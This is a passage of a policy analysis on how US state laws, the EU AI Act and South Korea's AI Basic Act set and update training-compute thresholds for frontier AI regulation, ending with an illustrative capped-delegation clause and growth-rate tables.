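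Large companies can benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, so the charge deserves attention even when a company proposes limits on itself. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection, because the Under Secretary could not lower a threshold to bring start-ups under the law. But large companies could lobby for framework requirements that matched their existing practices, and newer rivals would have to adopt those practices once they reached the large tier. Companies could also lobby for higher thresholds to escape the law, and the Under Secretary could exempt them but would have no clear power to bring them back under it.

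## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California has tried two ways of keeping a compute threshold up to date. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have let a state agency change the threshold, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves that decision to legislators and provides for them to receive advice every year. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. All three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

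### SB 1047's power to reset the threshold

Until January 1, 2027, SB 1047 would have covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. After that, the compute threshold would have been "a quantity of computing power determined by the Government Operations Agency", according to AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The agency would have had to update this threshold by regulation every year, along with a second compute threshold for companies that fine-tune an existing large model. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

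The legislature added this power partway through the bill's passage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists it among the committee's proposed amendments.

The agency could have raised or lowered the threshold by any amount, and this power had no sunset, but the agency had to target models that posed a significant risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The main check was a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve each regulation. The governor would have appointed five members, with Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, although one seat was for the AI industry. Whoever appointed a member could also dismiss that member at any time, which reduced the board's independence.

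The $100 million cost requirement would also have limited the agency, perhaps more than the drafters intended. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, and the price of cloud computing then halves. A developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 FLOP without reaching $100 million. The agency could not bring that model under the law by lowering the compute threshold, because the bill fixed the cost figure. The bill also raised that figure each year in line with consumer prices, while the price of computation was falling. Falling computing prices would have weakened SB 1047, much as inflation had weakened the tariffs that Congress fixed in dollars.

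### Why SB 53 relies on advice

In explaining his veto, Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when small, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". His stated reasons had little to do with delegation, but the agency could not have met his main objection, because the bill gave it no power to replace compute with another measure.

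The experts he then commissioned wanted more flexibility. Bommasani and colleagues recommended thresholds that are "readily updated to avoid ossification", but left open whether an agency or the legislature should update them.

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, let the state's Attorney General "adopt regulations to update the definition" of a large developer every year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill limited this power in words, allowing the definition to cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier" of AI. If the Attorney General decided that smaller or less advanced developers posed a catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to submit a proposal to the legislature and could not regulate those developers until a new law allowed it.

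The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, defended the clause as applying the experts' advice. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was subject to the law. This exaggerated the power, but the coalition argued more convincingly that the Attorney General's office was not expert in AI and that, because the bill said "may", it could go five years without examining the evidence. The coalition did not mention that the same official would sue developers who broke the law. Its letter also complained that a FLOP threshold would soon be obsolete and force another change in the law, but that is a reason to let someone update the threshold without new legislation.

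In early September the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the power. The committee's September *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this among several changes meant to "address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped mandatory audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Neither the veto message nor the expert report had called for the move from delegation to advice, so it looks like a political concession.

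The final law instead has the Department of Technology advise legislators each year on whether to change three definitions, which cover large frontier developers, frontier developers in general and the models they train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its advice can cover more than SB 1047's regulations could have. According to the committee, the department may recommend replacing compute and revenue with tests of what models can do. It must also follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the state law's purposes. If a federal agency raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP, the department might have to recommend the same for California.

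### The first round of advice

The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form and reviewed only those it received before June 1, 2026. According to *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the web page with the form, the department may publish responses with the senders' names, which would let voters see who asked for what.

The first report is due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. The legislature does not appear to have changed any of the three definitions since it passed SB 53.

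Even successful advice would take effect slowly. California bills normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, unless two-thirds of each house votes to speed them up. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore usually take effect in January 2028, 19 months after the comment deadline. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in June 2026 would take about 4.4 × 10^25 by the time the new definition applied. SB 1047 set January 1, 2027, the same date as the recommendation, as the deadline for a binding regulation.

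### What else can change in California

SB 53 delegates one small power to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents. The office may designate federal rules or guidance that a developer can follow instead of the state's reporting requirements. The federal standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and the office must withdraw the designation if they no longer are. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard also breaks California law. Federal officials therefore have some influence over a state duty, but they can't weaken it for long if the office withdraws the designation as required.

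Companies have much more freedom. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own safety framework covering ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the internal use of its models, but it does not set a standard for how safe the developer's practices must be. The developer must review the framework every year and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company violates its framework, but the law gives no official the power to reject a weaker one.

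AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this general approach, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Letting companies revise their own frameworks keeps the duties current, but those companies also pay for the safeguards, and one under commercial pressure may change its commitments instead of meeting them.

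### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and an amended, final version on March 27, 2026. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The office may adopt rules as needed "to implement the provisions" of the act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI.

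That power probably does not extend to the thresholds. A rule that replaced 10^26 with 10^27 would contradict the act, so a court would be unlikely to treat it as implementation. The office has a stronger case for setting rules on how developers count operations, which could determine whether the law covers a model close to the threshold. It could also specify what an incident report must contain. The act could have avoided this uncertainty by explicitly letting the office adjust the threshold.

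The March amendment also added a registration requirement, which the new office handles, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, large developers must keep the ownership and business information they file with the state up to date. Registration gives the office a list of the largest developers, but the office apparently cannot choose who is on it.

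The office will also publish annual reports, according to Government Technology. It could use them to recommend new thresholds, but legislators could ignore its advice, as they can in California. The Attorney General brings the lawsuits, so enforcement is separate from rulemaking, unlike in the July version of SB 53.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The legislature decided which developers the law covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the states mentions California's yearly review of definitions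 and New York's rulemaking power, but neither for Illinois, so changing the Illinois thresholds probably requires a new law. SB 315 also bars local governments from regulating AI, so Chicago could not set a lower threshold.

The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The statute sets requirements for auditors' access to information and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

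It is much less clear who decides what a competent audit involves. Bullock pointed out that no agency has explicit power to define the law's "generally accepted auditing standards". Illinois has no licensing system for the auditors. The agency named in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the state's emergency-management office, which is not an obvious source of auditing rules.

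AI auditors are still developing the kind of detailed professional standards that financial auditors follow. The California committee heard this concern in 2025, when it proposed adding audits to SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 to give the industry time to develop. Illinois gives the industry about 18 months from the law's signing. Unless officials or a professional body act first, audit firms and the developers who hire them will largely set the standards. SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue binding audit rules each year, which had to be at least consistent with federal guidance.

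### Who can change what

| Law | What can change without a new law | Who changes it | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | compute thresholds and audit rules | Government Operations Agency | the Board of Frontier Models, by withholding approval |
| SB 53 | which federal incident-reporting standards developers may use | Office of Emergency Services | the public, in comments on the regulation |
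| RAISE Act | details of implementation, but probably not thresholds | the office in the Department of Financial Services | the public, in comments; developers, in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | what counts as a generally accepted audit | auditors and developers, in practice | the Attorney General, by suing a developer |

In all three states, large developers can also revise their own safety frameworks, and outsiders can object only after the new version appears.

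None of the three laws clearly lets an official change a compute threshold. Legislators have kept that decision, even though Illinois's audit standard may affect a developer more than a modest change in the threshold would.

### Advice or delegation

One clear practical advantage of advice is that California's governor signed the bill that used it. Opponents of the July version of SB 53 targeted its delegation of power, even though the delegation was fairly careful. Advice also lets officials suggest a complete change of measure without raising the question of whether they have the power to make it.

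State legislatures can move quickly while they are still negotiating a law. New York amended the RAISE Act about three months after Hochul first signed it, and California rewrote SB 53's definitions days before the committee's final hearing. Yearly corrections to a number in an existing law attract less attention, and there is no record yet of any of these states making them.

SB 53 does not require the legislature to respond to the department's recommendations. If the department recommends 5 × 10^25 FLOP and nobody introduces a bill, the threshold stays at 10^26 and no member has to vote against the change. Voters can hold members responsible for a vote much more easily than for failing to introduce a bill. Under SB 1047, the old threshold would also have stayed in place if the agency missed its deadline, but the agency would have broken a legal duty to act.

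During the 2025 debate, the Chamber of Commerce coalition suggested an annual review by a legislative oversight committee, which would be a partial remedy. A firmer rule would require both houses to vote on the department's proposed definitions within a set time. Legislators could waive that rule, as the House did with its fast-track deadline in 2008, but they would at least have to do so openly.

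Advice is harder to act on when several states share a threshold. If California lowered its threshold in 2027, New York and Illinois would each need a bill to match it, and until they passed one, a developer could be covered in California and exempt in the other two states. Separate agencies could also choose different thresholds, but they could revise them without waiting for three legislatures to pass the same technical amendment.

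## The European Union and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea already have laws that let the executive raise or lower a compute threshold, while American legislators have only proposed one. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree.

### Which models the EU covers

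The AI Act puts some duties on every general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, and stricter duties on models with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It is hard to establish in advance whether a model has such capabilities, so the article presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does.

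Developers can estimate the figure with a short formula. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, give it as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of internal values the model uses at each step, and *D* is the number of training examples, usually fragments of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such values and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. By either method, a model from 2024 that anyone can download is nearly four times over the European threshold. Estimates can differ by up to a factor of two when someone has to guess the inputs, so an outsider could put a model close to the threshold on either side of it.

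A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks developers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts, so the two weeks can begin before the model is trained.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification, but it bears the burden of proving that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the developer can support with test scores or, before training, with forecasts of them. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance than one at 5 × 10^25. It will not accept safeguards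 as grounds for rebuttal. A company that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons still has to follow the stricter rules, although it can count the refusals toward meeting them.

The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first send a draft decision and let the developer respond.

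Rebuttal lets the Commission exempt individual models without changing the threshold for everyone. But if the threshold falls far behind the leading models, many developers will have a good argument that their models are not among the most advanced. The Commission would then have to write a reasoned decision for each developer, under a procedure that legislators meant for exceptions.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. The criteria include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts it appointed in June 2026. The stricter duties start when the Commission informs the developer. After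 six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Designation deals with one of the problems the FRONTIER Act leaves to Congress. If better algorithms let a developer build a leading model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can cover that model without lowering the threshold for everyone else. But the developer can't be sure beforehand whether the Commission will do so.

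### The power to amend the threshold

Article 51(3) provides that the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes or adds to non-essential parts of an EU law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. It sets no limit on the size or direction of a change, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators alongside compute. This power is wider than the one in the FRONTIER Act, which allows changes in only one direction.

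The law firm Pinsent Masons reads the article as requiring the Commission to update the thresholds. The word "shall" supports that reading, but "when necessary" gives the Commission considerable discretion to decide when an update is required.

The phrase "state of the art" mostly favors raising the compute threshold, because the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models. Suppose the leading models use 3 × 10^25 FLOP in one year and 10^27 a few years later. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would start out close to the leaders but later fall far behind them. It would then no longer fit the definition, even if it could still help someone build a weapon. The European Commission accepts this consequence and does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. The FRONTIER Act instead ties its thresholds to catastrophic risk, which does not fall just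 because a competitor releases a better model.

EU treaty law also lets legislators delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law and requires them to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, although Article 51 does not mention these limits. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 probably meets these requirements, since legislators expressly allowed for changes. A threshold so high that it covered nobody would be much harder to defend, for roughly the reason the US Supreme Court gave in *MCI v. AT&T*.

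The Commission has less power over the duties themselves. Article 55 contains the main duties for systemic-risk models, and it is not among the provisions that Article 97 lists as allowing delegated acts. The practical detail comes from a code of practice that companies may follow to show compliance. Following formal technical standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The FRONTIER Act does the reverse and delegates more power over the duties.

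### When silence continues the power

Article 97 gives the Commission its power over the threshold for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, or by around the start of November 2028. The power renews automatically for further five-year terms, with no limit on their number, unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the national governments and shares lawmaking power with the Parliament) opposes the extension at least three months before a term ends. The first deadline for opposing it is around May 1, 2029.

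Tariff authority under the 1934 Act expired unless Congress voted to renew it, so supporters of the program had to assemble a majority every few years. In the EU, a delegated power continues unless opponents assemble a majority to end it. This avoids accidental gaps like the one in 1949, but it also allows the power to continue for decades without any legislator having to defend it. The required report gives legislators an occasion to review the program, but they don't have to vote on renewing it.

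The Parliament and the Council have stronger controls between renewals than Congress does. Either can revoke the power at any time, although delegated acts already in force remain valid, much as trade agreements outlasted the president's authority to make them. Each delegated act also goes to both institutions before it takes effect, and either can block it by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. They can't amend the act, so the choice resembles the yes-or-no vote under fast track, except that the act takes effect if neither institution objects.

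In the EU, a single institution can stop a change in the threshold, and the Commission cannot override that decision. *INS v. Chadha* rules out this kind of control in the United States.

The required majorities make it hard to block the Commission. The Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, so an absent member in effect supports the Commission. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A modest technical change will probably never attract that much opposition.

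These controls also work only when the Commission acts. If it leaves an outdated threshold in place, legislators have no delegated act to object to, and revoking the power would only make the threshold harder to change. They could amend the Act themselves, but EU legislation normally starts with a Commission proposal.

A government or the Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did this over hormone-disrupting chemicals, and in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) the EU's General Court held that the Commission had broken the law by not adopting delegated acts on them. A similar case under the AI Act would be much harder to win, because the chemicals law set a deadline, while the AI Act requires a new threshold only "when necessary".

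### Why the number is still 10^25

The European Commission has not changed the threshold. In late November 2026, *Article 51*, its online copy of the current text, still gave 10^25, and the Commission appears not to have published a draft delegated act to change it.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to brief national governments in September on updating the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, also supported revising it.

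The most detailed technical advice comes from a study by Erben and colleagues, which the Commission's research service commissioned and published in October 2025 without adopting it as the Commission's position. They recommend a threshold of 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would aim for a threshold that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient the algorithms have become.

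Their recommendation would soon be out of date without the reviews. They report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, growth in compute would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half.

One of their reasons for a higher threshold is that regulators can assess only so many models. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Earlier that year, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) had expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. A small team will probably do better work on 15 models than on 60. But Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art and does not mention staffing. If the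 Commission raised the threshold mainly to fit its budget, the models covered by the law would depend on how many inspectors the Commission had.

Legislators could have changed the threshold themselves in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to simplify the Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 left the threshold unchanged, and CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, complained that it had missed a chance to raise an "outdated" number. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the threshold or the power to amend it. *Chapter XI*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended text, shows that the omnibus gave the Commission two new powers with their own five-year terms, but the term for the Article 51(3) power still runs from August 2024.

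The only clear reason reported for the Commission's caution is that it preferred to keep the threshold separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules. That explains why the omnibus did not include a new threshold, but not why the Commission has not adopted a delegated act. Reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' summary of a report on an internal note, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change. It may have wanted to give companies a stable rule as enforcement began, or thought that rebuttals would deal with the worst cases. The FRONTIER Act would require an explanation, but Article 51(3) does not.

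### Numbers in the guidelines

The Commission has moved faster when it did not need a delegated act. Its July 2025 guidelines set a second compute threshold, not found in the AI Act, for judging whether a model is general-purpose. To qualify, a model must normally have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission proposed a lower value, consulted the public for a month and then raised it, partly because the proposed value rested on examples of research models from universities and nonprofits.

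The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores the 10^23 figure is taking a risk. The Commission can revise the figure without giving the Parliament or the Council three months to object.

The guidelines also cover how to count training compute, which can matter as much as the threshold. Erben and colleagues discuss a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Adding up the compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but they would count only the largest model, which gives 10^25. That tenfold difference is as large as the increase in the threshold that they recommend. If a legislature limits changes to the threshold but leaves the counting method to guidelines, whoever writes the guidelines can still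 change which models are covered.

### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system whose total training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

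The decree that took effect with the law sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. A system must also meet criteria on how advanced and how risky it is, so a powerful but harmless system can fall outside the safety duties without its developer having to rebut a presumption. The ministry took formal comments on a draft of the decree for 40 days, from November 12 to December 22, 2025.

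The statute does little to limit later changes. Article 32 sets no minimum or maximum for the threshold, lists no factors for the government to consider, and includes no review or expiry date. It does require the threshold to be an amount of training compute. The government can choose any amount, but it would need a new law to cover a system on the basis of test results alone.

Most of the other limits come from general Korean law. The constitution allows a presidential decree only on matters that a statute has delegated with a specific scope. The government normally has to publish a draft for at least 40 days, and the cabinet then considers it. The National Assembly receives the finished decree and can tell the government that it conflicts with the statute, but the Assembly would have to pass a law to overturn the decree. The 1934 Act required even less procedure, but it capped the size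 of each change.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Current threshold | 10^25 FLOP, in the statute | 10^26 FLOP, in the decree |
| Range of permitted changes | no limit, up or down | no limit, up or down |
| What triggers a change | the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | nothing specific; the government decides |
| Duration of the power | five years, extended automatically | no end date |
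| Legislative control | the Parliament or the Council can block a change or revoke the power | the National Assembly can object, but needs a new law to overturn a change |

Neither law limits how far the executive can raise or lower the threshold. The European law relies on a stated purpose and on two institutions that can block a change, while the Korean law relies mostly on the government's own judgment and ordinary procedure. The Korean government can probably act faster. After a 40-day comment period, a new threshold could take effect within a few months, while the Commission would have to consult national experts and then wait three to six months for objections.

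The Commission received a recommendation for a threshold of 10^26 in October 2025. Even with the longest objection period, it could have had a new threshold in force before enforcement began in August 2026, so a slow procedure does not seem to have held it back.

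## A compute-threshold clause drafted on the 1934 pattern

The 1934 Act capped each change to a tariff, but neither the EU nor South Korea caps how far its executive can move a compute threshold. The clause below adds such a cap to a law whose threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP. It is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

> (a) The purpose of this section is to apply the safety duties in this Act to AI models that present a serious risk of mass casualties, and not to other models.
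>
> (b) The Agency may change the compute threshold by regulation if it finds as a fact that the existing threshold misses models that present this risk, or covers many that do not, and that the change will serve the purpose of this section.
>
> (c) The Agency may not set the threshold more than 50 percent above or below 10^26 FLOP.
>
> (d) The Agency's power to change the threshold ends three years after this Act becomes law. The threshold then in force remains in force.
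>
> (e) Before changing the threshold, the Agency must publish the proposed figure and its evidence, and give anyone interested at least 30 days to respond.
>
> (f) The Agency must first seek written technical advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Department of Energy.
>
> (g) The Agency may not use this section to create a new kind of duty or to replace training compute with another measure.

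Paragraph (c) measures every change from 10^26, so the agency could not halve the threshold twice. The phrase "existing rate" in the 1934 Act arguably allowed repeated halving of tariffs. Paragraph (g) is the counterpart of the Act's ban on moving goods between the free and dutiable lists. Under it, the agency could decide which developers must publish a safety framework, but it could not make them apply for a license.

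The U.S. Congress (1934) also exempted any product covered by a trade agreement from the flexible tariff, so the president could not use the old cost formula to undo what he had negotiated. A drafter today could copy this by barring other agencies from using an older statute to set a different compute threshold for the same duties. The clause does not require an agreement with another government, because an agency correcting an outdated number usually has nobody to bargain with.

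The 50 percent limit lets the agency halve the threshold but multiply it by only 1.5. Changes within that range affect very few models. On a mid-2025 list of large models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4, at very roughly 1.5 × 10^26, had compute estimates above 10^26. The lowest threshold that the clause permits would have added GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth, and the highest would have left Claude Opus 4 right at the line. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is more than the clause would let the agency change the threshold. Developers know their own totals, but outsiders often could not tell whether a change had covered the right models.

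### How long an increase lasts

Suppose the largest training runs grow by a factor of *g* every year, and the agency raises the threshold at the same pace. After *t* years it will have multiplied the threshold by *g*^*t*. If the law permits a total increase by a factor of *B*, the agency reaches the limit when *g*^*t* = *B*, which gives

*t* = ln *B* / ln *g*.

The midpoint of the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Erben and colleagues reported is 4.5, slightly below the latest estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year.

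| Yearly growth in the largest runs | A 50 percent increase lasts | A tenfold increase lasts | Increase needed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5 months | 20 months | 64-fold |
| 4.5-fold | 3.2 months | 18 months | 91-fold |
| 5-fold | 3.0 months | 17 months | 125-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.7 months | 15 months | 216-fold |

A notice-and-comment rule can easily take longer than three months. An agency that wanted to keep up with the largest runs would therefore need to change the threshold by the full 50 percent before it had finished its first regulation, and could make no further increases in its three-year term. Presidents could work within the same percentage for years under the 1934 Act because tariff rates, unlike the compute used in the largest runs, did not double every five months.

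Epoch AI warns that growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, although developers could respond by using more chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold would last two and a half years, but a 50 percent increase would still last only about five months.

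The growth rate also depends on which models the agency follows, because the models that use the most compute are not always the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did. That is less than 1.6-fold growth a year, so a 50 percent increase in the threshold would have lasted at least 11 months. Epoch AI thought the slowdown was probably temporary.

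### How long a reduction lasts

Better algorithms and training data, by contrast, are reasons to lower the threshold. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, an agency that wants to keep covering that capability has to divide the threshold by three annually. After three years, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24. A single 50 percent cut would keep up for ln 2 / ln 3 years, or just under eight months.

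The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's research on models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch reported that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The research covered only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025, covered models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fitted a trend line to the models that had reached that level with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and a fast rate adds urgency to its case. But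 other researchers have also revised their estimates upward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many tests on a single scale and produced efficiency estimates that were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them.

The best guess in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

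| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after three years | A 50 percent cut lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 3.6 months |
| 50-fold | 8 × 10^20 | 2.1 months |

At the fiftyfold rate, a single Nvidia A100 processor could reach the last of these totals in about a month. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. No permitted range could fix that, because the agency would have to regulate almost everyone who owned a computer with a good graphics card.

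The Epoch AI newsletter gives several reasons to distrust all of these rates. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few data points, and some developers tune their models to do well on popular tests. The gains may also depend on scale. In one set of experiments, a modern model design needed about 6 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. These experiments used far less compute than any law covers, but if the pattern continues at much larger scales, small developers gain less from new methods than the averages suggest, and the agency could lower the threshold more slowly.

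An agency would therefore have to choose a new threshold without knowing even roughly how fast the old one was becoming outdated. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence would help, since outsiders could at least see what rate it had assumed.

### What the threshold is meant to hold constant

Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow and lowering it as algorithms improve are both reasonable policies, but they serve different aims. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, they lead to very different thresholds after three years.

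| What the law holds constant | Assumption | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the largest training run | runs grow fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| The number itself | none | 10^26 |
| Capability | compute needed falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Capability | compute needed falls tenfold a year | 10^23 |

The highest figure is 125,000 times the lowest. A 50 percent range is too narrow for either aim, and a range wide enough for both would hardly limit the agency. Congress can't choose a sensible range until it decides what the agency should hold constant.

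If the threshold stays fixed, the law will cover many more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The figures were about 10 and 61 in its low scenario, where investment levels off, and about 80 and 528 in its high scenario. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, by projecting the total compute available for AI and dividing it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Both forecasts rely on a database of notable models and probably miss some smaller ones, but they also count some models that would not be sold in the country that sets the threshold.

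Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth, so a ratio to the largest run is a fairly good way to keep an agency's workload steady. A legislature could turn the ratio into a range, for instance by requiring the agency to keep the threshold between a twentieth and a fifth of the largest run that developers have reported to it. Officials could still choose a threshold within the range, but the range would have the same drawback as any formula based on rivals' training runs.

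Keeping the number of firms steady is a different goal from keeping the number of models steady, because one company can train several large models. Limits on revenue or spending, like those in the FRONTIER Act, control the number of firms more directly than limits on compute do.

Paragraph (a) of the illustrative clause names a risk, which suggests that the threshold should track a fixed level of capability. Over three years, that could lower the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level, and most of them would present no serious risk. The agency could reasonably stop lowering the threshold well before it reached that level and use tests to find the dangerous models, but paragraph (g) would have to allow this.

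Congress could also set two thresholds. A low one, which the agency would adjust for algorithmic progress, could trigger a short notification and a few tests. A high one, which would track the size of the largest training runs, could trigger audits.

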